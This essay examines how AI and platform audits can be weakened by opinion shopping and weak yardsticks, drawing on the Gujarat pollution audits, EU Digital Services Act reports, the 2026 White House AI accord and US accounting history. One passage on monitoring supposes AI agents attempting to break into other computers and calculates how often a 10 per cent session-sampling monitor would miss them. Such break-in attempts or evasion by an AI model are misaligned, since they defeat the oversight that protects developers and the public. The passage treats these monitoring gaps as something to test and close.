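Suppose the company behind the school chatbot asks five auditors what pass mark they would set for refusing weapons requests. All five answer honestly, giving 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99 per cent. The company hires the auditor who said 95. The pass mark is now two points below the average answer, although no auditor lowered a standard to get the job. If other companies choose the same way, the auditor who said 99 will have to lower the mark or find other work.

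The school districts might object if they knew, but they never hear from the four auditors the company turned down. All five auditors would also have written much the same conclusion, that the chatbot met the criteria in all material respects.

Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping", and accountants call it opinion shopping. A company can shop before the audit by asking how each audit firm would treat a doubtful point, or afterwards by replacing a firm that gave an unfavorable report.

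California's SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor still knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is strict. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five years, and thinks a strict report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. A strict report then costs the auditor an average of $200,000 in lost fees. If a false report has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 million loss in damages and lost business, its average cost is only $50,000. If an inspector re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, that average rises to $1 million. However, the inspector would find nothing false in the report of an auditor who had chosen a pass mark of 95 per cent and accurately measured the system against it.

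### Reputation and liability

An auditor known for strictness should be able to charge more, because its approval is worth more to buyers. This works only if buyers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones and care about the difference. A company that wants a certificate for a sales brochure may prefer an auditor known for being easy to deal with.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that large firms in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, and mention some evidence that more accurate pollution auditors could charge higher prices. But they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets can't keep reports reliable without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated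 and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

The threat of a lawsuit can make an auditor more careful, but a reader who relied on a weak criterion would struggle to win a case if the auditor had disclosed it and applied it correctly. Fear of liability can also lead auditors to say less, as it seems to have in the European platform audits.

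### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The law sets a limit for each pollutant, so neither the factory nor the auditor can influence the criterion.

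As safeguards, the system limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same factory, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But factories in the study that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

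Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
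- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned that this might happen. The legal limit for suspended particles in the air was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 7 per cent of factories above the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors reported 73 per cent of factories just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings were in that range. Many auditors seem to have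 made up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

Under the old system, the engineers found 56 per cent of readings across all pollutants within the limit, and the auditors reported about 29 percentage points more. Under the new system, this gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39 per cent of factories just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

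Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations where the researchers had assigned it and the central fund paid it. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the change. This is strong evidence that the auditors knew how to do the job and that the old system discouraged them from doing it.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

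Honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

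The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, and warned that the effect might fade if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

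A precise legal limit didn't make these audits truthful, so supporters of public standards can't rely on fixed criteria alone. But Duflo and colleagues didn't test what happens when auditors write the criteria. An auditor free to set the limit at 400 milligrams could have reported accurate readings and still passed most of the same factories, and the engineers would have confirmed those readings.

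### Whose benchmarks the platform audits used

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines choose and pay the firms that do their yearly audits. Many of the audited duties depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently", which the Act doesn't define.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Before an audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor must define the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information. The criteria therefore start from the platform's view of what to measure, although the auditor chooses how to measure it without the platform's influence. The auditor sets out its methods in the report and discloses any later changes to them.

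The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the European Commission tells the auditor to choose "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

Brown reported that audit firms wrote their own criteria from the text of the law. The reports from the first round, in late 2024, suggest that some firms wrote very little. Holznagel (2025), who read most of the reports, found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY copied the legal text into its report on Facebook as the criterion and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where there was one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY had called one of Meta's definitions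 inadequate.

| Duty | Yardstick in the first round | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content | Seven violations in a year lead to a 24-hour block | Facebook |
| Handle users' complaints in a "timely" way | 72 hours | Facebook |
| Write terms and conditions in clear, plain language | Specific readability tests | FTI Consulting, the auditor of X |

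Seven violations is a generous threshold, and a regulator or a victims' group might have picked two. Holznagel argues that auditors should have interpreted the law themselves, because the Act requires them to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. He thinks the reference to benchmarks should cover only technical metrics. The Commission's instructions on "positive with comments" make that view harder to defend, since the Commission expects auditors to find a platform compliant under a benchmark even when they have doubts about the benchmark.

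Platforms must let influencers declare that a post is an advertisement. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms and found that the auditors interpreted this duty inconsistently and tested it with varying rigour, but judged all eight platforms compliant.

The most important duties are also the vaguest. Platforms have to assess the risks their services pose to society, including those from their recommendation algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do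 this, but didn't say whether any particular launch should have been assessed.

EY went further in its report on YouTube and declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms. It did check that the main factors listed in YouTube's public explanation matched the documentation and code. This check would catch a false description of the recommendation system, but not an accurately described system that steers teenagers towards harmful videos.

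### How the verdicts fell

The overall verdicts look severe. According to Compact, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. In the second round, in late 2025, KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions, one "positive with comments" for Snapchat and one fully positive opinion for the pornography site Stripchat. It treated Facebook and Instagram separately.

But a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 50 duties and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, about 95 per cent of audits would be negative overall. The conclusions on individual duties tell readers more. KPMG (2026), which performs some of these audits itself, compared the first two rounds:

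| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems that the first audits found. But new platforms joined in the second round, and one platform replaced an auditor that had been critical. The shares also add up to 100 per cent, so they presumably leave out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. Unless someone independently re-measures the results, as happened in Gujarat, readers can't tell how much of the change came from platforms improving and how much from auditors being more lenient.

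Readers can also miss the auditor's reservations. The audit report that Google (2025) published on its app store includes a summary that puts "positive" and "positive with comments" in one category, "In compliance". Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the auditor had doubts about a benchmark.

Some of the largest gaps concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms reasoned that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Their industry group had recommended this approach, but Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding conclusions this way. Albert thinks the firms' underlying motive was fear of liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

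On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the finding. EY had given no conclusion on the risk assessment and mitigation duties in the first round. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so if auditors wait for it to finish, readers may get no independent view of the most serious problems for years.

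In the 2026 round, some platforms had an outside yardstick for one of the vague duties, protecting minors, because the Commission had published guidelines on it in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compared their own processes with those guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Some reports were still unpublished on 1 December, so it is too early to compare the 2026 verdicts with earlier ones.

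These audits will soon cover OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, the first audited period starts four months after notification of the designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish the report. If the Commission issues no guidelines on what a chatbot should tell a distressed teenager, the auditor will have to start from OpenAI's benchmarks.

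### X changes its auditor

FTI, which audited the social network X, was also the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce that assessment. FTI reported its findings even though the Commission was already investigating X over the same duties.

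X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on matters under investigation. BDO belongs to the industry group that advises against giving such conclusions.

This looks like opinion shopping, and X could easily have predicted the result. But the reports don't establish X's motive. Changing auditors can also be healthy, and Albert points out that some other EU audit rules require it.

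The other platforms are evidence against the idea that companies routinely dismiss critical auditors. Only X and AliExpress, a shopping site, changed firms between the first two rounds. Every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, so 16 of the 18 platforms that received one kept their auditor. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative finding on a politically sensitive duty. But companies may tolerate criticism on small points, and an auditor who expects to lose a client over a large one may never raise it.

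The reports also don't prove that FTI is stricter than its competitors. X may have complied less than other platforms, and no second auditor examined the same platform over the same period. The audits show most clearly that when the law left a term undefined, auditors often accepted the client's definition. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission's rules and the novelty of the law also encouraged auditors to do this.

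### Remedies for false readings and weak yardsticks

A lenient auditor can report false evidence or apply a weak criterion. The Gujarat reforms were designed to prevent false evidence, and some would do little about weak criteria.

Assigning auditors ends opinion shopping, because a company can't hire the auditor with the 95 per cent pass mark or dismiss the one with 99. Anthropic has suggested random assignment for developers of advanced models. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer works, so a regulator could assign one for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. But assignment can't help much if most auditors share lenient habits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG performed 17 of the first 19 platform audits, so random assignment would probably have given X one of them, and all three belong to the group that advised silence during investigations.

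Pooled payment works best when auditors are also assigned to companies. AI companies could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could pay the auditors from it. If companies still chose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would get more work. The fee also has to cover the cost of proper testing, or auditors will test less thoroughly, whoever pays them. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't help, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money and do the same work.

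Repeat checks are the best protection against invented or careless results. For the school chatbot, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the weapons requests on the same version. Chatbots don't always give the same answer, so both teams would need to run each request several times and agree beforehand how large a difference counts as suspicious. A body such as the proposed "auditor of auditors" could organise this. To catch a weak criterion, the second team would also need a test that the first auditor hadn't written.

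Publishing the criteria lets outsiders challenge a weak yardstick. The public knows about Facebook's seven violations only because the audit report disclosed them. In Gujarat, the law already fixed the pollution limits, but this did not stop auditors from inventing readings below them. Disclosure also works only if someone with some power reads it, such as a regulator who can reject a benchmark.

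Having someone other than the auditor write the standard helps only if the writer defines the terms that matter. The EU lawmakers who wrote the Digital Services Act had no clients to please, but they left "frequently" undefined, so Facebook defined it. An auditor's definition might well have been stricter than Facebook's. The Commission's guidelines on minors are a better model because they give auditors specific criteria that neither the auditors nor the platforms control.

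The most promising combination is minimum criteria set by an outside body, auditors whom the company can't choose or dismiss, and random repeat checks. Auditors could still add their own tests beyond the minimum, and they wouldn't lose business by making those tests difficult.

### A study of AI auditors

Researchers could test the central claim by letting auditors write their own criteria and varying only who hires them. They would recruit companies with similar products, such as school chatbots. Half the companies, chosen at random, would hire and pay an auditor as usual. The other half would get a randomly assigned auditor paid from a common fund. Fees would be the same in both groups, and where possible the same audit firms would work in both, as some did in Gujarat.

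To measure how demanding each auditor's criteria were, the researchers would apply them to a fixed set of reference chatbots that the auditors had never seen. If 18 of 20 chatbots passed one auditor's test and only nine passed another's, the first test would be easier. The researchers would also have an independent laboratory repeat some of each auditor's measurements, so they could distinguish an auditor who wrote an easy test from one who misreported the results of a hard test.

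Researchers could also give every company's chatbot the same secret test and count how often an auditor passed a chatbot that failed it. Because the companies were divided at random, any flaws in the test should affect both groups about equally. If auditors wrongly passed 30 per cent of chatbots when companies hired them and 10 per cent when they didn't, the study would need about 62 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

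Such a study would show whether auditors who write their own criteria go easy on the clients who hire them. To learn whether fixed criteria would reduce the problem, the researchers would need two more groups in which every auditor used the same written test. Comparing the effect of payment under the two kinds of criteria would take a larger sample, roughly 500 audits in total if the difference is of similar size. Audits by the same firm tend to resemble one another, which would raise that number, and there may not yet be enough AI audit firms to run such a study.

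California could run a smaller version once it begins designating auditors. Its agency could offer subsidised audits to companies that agree to let a lottery decide whether they choose their own auditor. Companies confident of passing would be more likely to volunteer, so the result might understate how easy auditors go on the others.

Researchers could run a weaker test sooner with existing records. Whenever the Commission makes a final decision on one of a platform's duties, they could look up what the auditor concluded about that duty for the same period. These cases wouldn't represent all audits, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach. But if auditors had repeatedly approved conduct that the Commission later found illegal, researchers could check the audit reports to see whether the auditors had misjudged the evidence or accepted the platform's benchmark.

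## Whether audits can begin before standards exist

The auditors of Europe's large platforms had a law to work from, though it left terms such as "frequently" undefined. Auditors of the most advanced American AI models will soon start work with less guidance. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before they are due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls. Some business groups think rules for AI auditors should wait for objective standards. Others think the standards will emerge only from doing audits, and that until then companies will be judging themselves.

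### How few standards there are

Few agreed and detailed standards exist for AI audits, so auditors have to piece together their own. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and found auditors doing this. Auditors have more to work with now, but ISO/IEC 42006 and Europe's EN 18286 concern how certifiers and companies work, and AIUC-1 sets no maximum failure rate.

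The research is also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on "system integration audits", which examine how an AI model works together with its data, its users and other software. For the school chatbot, such an audit might check what happens when the chatbot passes a pupil's message to the school's email system. Aircraft makers have had audits like this since the 1960s. An independent auditor follows a recognised standard and tests the whole system for system-level faults.

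Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, added some papers of their own, and screened 4,259 documents. They kept 58 that proposed, carried out or reviewed an audit of this kind, then recorded who did the auditing, what the auditors measured and what they produced.

| What the documents contained | Number of the 58 |
|---|---|
| A proposal for an audit method, as opposed to the use of an existing one | 38 |
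| The word "auditor" | 26 |
| A part in the audit for developers of the audited system | 27 |
| A pass/fail result or a similar category | 20 |
| A standard or certification as an output | 2 |

The proposals took more than 28 forms, including scorecards, plug-ins and mobile apps. The 32 documents that don't use the word "auditor" may still give the job to someone, such as a doctor or a developer. Most of those that do use the word don't describe the auditor's position or qualifications, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the result when several people share the work. The documents name 33 qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust. Some measure only the model and present the result as the whole system's performance.

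The review covers only one part of AI auditing, and its searches are two years old. Davis and colleagues also left out ISO and IEEE standards, partly because those documents were hard to obtain, so the review can't show that no standards exist. It is stronger evidence that researchers hadn't agreed on a method. Most of the methods were only proposals, so nobody could know whether two auditors using the same one would reach the same result.

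### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. By December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

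webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
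2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

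Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it and only broad requirements for the outside assessment (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies also appear able to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Two signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, each called it "a start".

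The accord had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| The end of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for building the technical controls |
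| The end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee to check how well it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no fixed deadline for finishing. Still, these dates come well before 2028, when Illinois's first compulsory audits take place and California must have a process for designating auditors. Europe has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

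One signatory, Anthropic, had already started. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them itself, and in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether the arrangement would amount to meaningful oversight. The other five companies could follow Anthropic's example or do much less and still comply with the accord.

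### What the auditor does in January

An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 has to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. Someone hired on 31 December to audit controls against standards due on 31 January can't do that. The accord doesn't require ISAE 3000, so a less careful auditor could accept the job anyway. That auditor would then stand to lose the fee if the standards turned out to be too vague to use.

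A two-stage contract would let an auditor start before the standards exist. In the first stage, the auditor would learn how the company's systems work, check that it has the access it was promised, and record which controls exist. This work is useful without a pass mark, and it would produce a list of facts. Once the company had written its standards, the auditor would decide whether they were good enough to support a conclusion. If not, the auditor could decline the second stage and still be paid for the first.

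A control can also be "operating as intended" and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. Suppose a developer's internal standard requires software to check a random 10 per cent of its AI agents' work sessions for attempts to break into other computers. If the auditor confirms that the software does this, the control is operating as intended, but a single break-in attempt still has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Even if agents made ten attempts in ten separate sessions, the software would have a 35 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.9¹⁰).

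Accountants distinguish between whether a control works as designed and whether the design is adequate. The accord clearly covers the first question. An auditor could argue that it also covers the second, because the company presumably intends to catch break-ins and this control will miss most of them. Whether the auditor takes that view and the client accepts it will probably depend on the contract.

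### Who writes the first yardstick

The December commitment is to "internal" standards, so the obvious choice is for each company to write its own. This is quick, and each company knows its own systems, but the six sets of standards may have little in common. A developer that checks 10 per cent of sessions and one that checks every session could both get a clean report.

The auditor could help improve the standards, since after spending January inside the company it may know better than anyone what they lack. But an auditor who drafts the rule on checking sessions will find it awkward to report in March that the rule is too weak. It would be safer for the auditor to list the gaps and let the company write the rules, or for the company to hire one firm to advise and another to audit.

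The companies could also write common standards at their regular meetings. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Common standards would make the audits easier to compare. However, six competitors who need to agree quickly are likely to settle on what all of them already do. Jin and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the standard for DNA software.

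Governments could write the standards, or at least approve them. Microsoft, which isn't among the six signatories, takes roughly this position in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026). It wants governments to build safety standards on practices already emerging in industry and keep authority over the requirements. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reported in October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents. If the task force shared those reports with auditors, the auditors would at least know which controls had failed in practice.

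None of the alternatives is likely to be ready by the end of January, so the first audits under the accord will probably use criteria that the auditees wrote. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions unanswered. The most urgent of those questions for an auditor is what to measure.

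### Avani Desai's criticism

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a compliance firm and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but objected that it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

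One of her examples is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. The firm's objectivity is doubtful, and customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the main risks lie outside the scope. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review. She also wants minimum qualifications, and accreditation where appropriate.

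Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Requiring accreditation could keep out research groups such as METR, which know a great deal about testing models but don't come from the assurance profession. Desai acknowledges that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and she worries about pricing out smaller developers. Her commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but the gap she describes is real, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord's short text.

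*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another working auditor, makes a similar appeal on the grounds that rules protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. This reason applies especially when standards are thin. Suppose a thorough audit of a developer's controls costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. If both satisfy the accord and the findings stay private, the thorough auditor has little to offer for the extra $1.8 million, except to a developer that wants to know how well its controls work.

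### The case for waiting

The trade associations that opposed California's AB 1405, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that rules for AI auditors were premature without objective standards to audit against. Their argument has merit for audits that end in a verdict, such as certifying that a chatbot is safe. If nobody has agreed what counts as safe, a register of qualified auditors may lead buyers to trust their certificates too much. Early rules can also entrench poor methods, since auditors who have built a business on a method will defend it.

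Critics of the companies share part of this worry. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. But a group with that concern will want the system built well, not necessarily delayed.

The associations' argument is weaker against conduct rules, which make up most of AB 1405. An auditor who designed the client's controls shouldn't audit them, whatever the pass mark for weapons requests and even if none has been set. The same goes for keeping evidence and disclosing what the auditor didn't examine. A state could also meet the associations' request for certified, accountable professionals without any technical standards for AI. California's legislators passed the bill, which requires recognised standards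 only where appropriate ones exist.

A decision to wait for standards also needs an end date. According to Krywko, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that continues, the standards may never be complete, and a company that doesn't want an audit can always cite what is missing as a reason to put it off.

### The case for starting

People who want to start audits now argue that auditors will write better criteria after trying the work, because good criteria depend on facts that a committee can't learn through discussion alone. These include how many sessions an auditor needs to read before the findings stop changing, which logs developers fail to keep, and whether an outsider can reproduce an internal test in a week or needs two months.

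Early audits can also turn up facts that are damaging under any standard. Without an audit, the only account of a developer's controls is the developer's own. If the developer says it investigates every alert from its monitoring software, and an auditor finds 400 that nobody opened, the board doesn't need a threshold to see the problem.

But practice doesn't turn into standards unless auditors can learn from one another. If six auditors each find that the 10 per cent rule misses most break-ins, and each tells only its client, the next auditor has to discover the problem again. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a board committee, and the company apparently decides whether to publish it. METR's published assessments of Anthropic could therefore contribute more to future standards than five thorough but confidential reports.

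### How American financial auditing began

Both sides can find support in the history of company accounts. Congress required audits long before the profession had written general standards for them.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1917 | The Federal Reserve publishes recommended procedures for auditing balance sheets |
| 1933–34 | Congress requires audited accounts from companies selling new securities to the public, and creates the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extends audits to listed companies' annual reports |
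| 1937 | The SEC rules that accountants with a substantial financial interest in a company aren't independent of it |
| 1939 | After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the profession tells auditors to attend stock counts and check debts with customers |
| 1941 | The SEC requires auditors to state whether they followed "generally accepted auditing standards" |
| 1947–49 | The American Institute of Accountants, forerunner of the AICPA, drafts nine general standards, its members approve them in 1948, and it adds a tenth the following year |
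| 2002 | Congress creates the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of public companies |

If Congress had waited for general auditing standards, investors would have gone without compulsory audits for about 15 years. For several years in the 1940s, auditors had to state that they had followed generally accepted standards that nobody had written down as a set. Illinois has put its AI auditors in much the same position.

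The early audits could be bad, though. McKesson & Robbins was a drug company whose accounts passed several years of audits by Price Waterhouse. In December 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of its $87 million in assets didn't exist. The president had invented stock in warehouses and money owed by customers. Auditors knew how to check stock by visiting warehouses and debts by writing to customers, but the profession treated both checks as optional. The SEC concluded that the audits had, in form, largely met the requirements accountants then considered mandatory, but it faulted the way the auditors had carried them out.

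Investors relied for years on an examination that left out the obvious checks, which is an argument for waiting until standards exist. But the profession made those checks standard within a year of the scandal, after leaving them optional for decades, and this supports starting early. The argument for starting is somewhat stronger, because it is hard to see what would have prompted the change if nobody had been relying on audits. However, the change came only after people lost money on McKesson's shares, and an engineered epidemic would do too much harm for society to learn the same way.

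Financial auditors in 1933 could also draw on centuries of double-entry bookkeeping and the Federal Reserve's recommended procedures, while AI auditors today have no equivalent. The accounting profession adopted six broad rules as criteria in 1934 and kept adding detail. The Securities Act made accountants liable to investors for misleading statements they had certified, and the SEC could reject a company's accounts. The accord includes no such liability or regulator. In that respect it resembles the voluntary audits that many American companies bought before 1933 more than the compulsory ones that followed.

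The later history gives less support to the idea that the industry can finish the job alone. The accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards and mostly policed itself for more than 50 years after 1948, until Enron and WorldCom collapsed. When the PCAOB took over, it adopted the profession's existing standards as its starting point. So the standards that grew out of practice were good enough to keep, at least for a while, but enforcement was weak because it was left to the people who had to follow them.

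This is one country's experience with one kind of audit, and nobody can know how it would have gone if the standards had been written first. But it shows that audits can begin before standards exist and improve over time. It also suggests that the rule on independence shouldn't wait, since the SEC acted on independence a decade before the general standards appeared.

### What an early auditor can report

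An auditor working in early 2027 can be useful and honest by claiming less. In the example of the developer that monitors its agents' sessions, suppose the internal standard also requires staff to investigate every alert within 48 hours. The auditor draws 300 alerts at random and finds that staff met the deadline for 297.

| Part of the report | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | The monitoring of agents in use during February, excluding models still in training |
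| Criteria | The company's internal standard of 31 January, which the company wrote |
| Finding | Staff investigated 297 of 300 alerts on time |
| Gaps | The standard sets no minimum for the share of break-in attempts that monitoring must catch, and the auditor didn't test this |
| Conclusion | The company broke its 48-hour rule for 1 per cent of the sampled alerts; no opinion on whether its models are safe |

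Based on this sample, the true share of late investigations could be as high as about 3 per cent. The auditor should add that figure, because the standard allows no late investigations and the board may want to know whether it has a few slips or a staffing problem.

The auditor shouldn't write that the company "complies with the accord" or that its controls are "adequate", because the accord is too broad to test against and nobody has defined "adequate". The auditor can fairly write that the standard has no rule on something that matters. Readers can check that claim by reading the standard, and it gives whoever writes the next version something to start from.

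A cautious report can still mislead if the company's marketing staff shorten its five rows to "independently audited". The contract should therefore let the auditor publish the scope, criteria and gaps, and correct the company in public if it misdescribes the result. Illinois and California both allow redactions for security, and an auditor could accept them too, provided readers can see that something is missing.

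### Signs that practice is converging

One sign that standards are emerging would be auditors using criteria that neither they nor their clients wrote. Another would be audit reports that explain their sample sizes by citing a common rule. A growing number of audits wouldn't show this, since each could use different criteria. Repeating the review by Davis and colleagues could also help. If most new papers applied an existing method and named who was responsible for the result, the field would have changed since 2024.

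The best evidence would come from two auditors examining the same controls separately. Suppose they each judge 20 controls and agree on 17, or 85 per cent. If each of them passes 80 per cent of controls, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The task force could ask the six companies to pay for a few of these double audits in 2027. The controls on which the auditors disagreed would show where a written standard was most needed.

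Auditors can also agree on a poor method. Before 1939, accountants broadly agreed that they didn't have to visit a company's warehouse to check its stock. Developers might likewise settle on checking 10 per cent of sessions because it is cheap, and every auditor might then accept this. A company could test the 10 per cent rule by staging harmless break-in attempts without warning its monitoring staff, and having the auditor count how many the staff caught.
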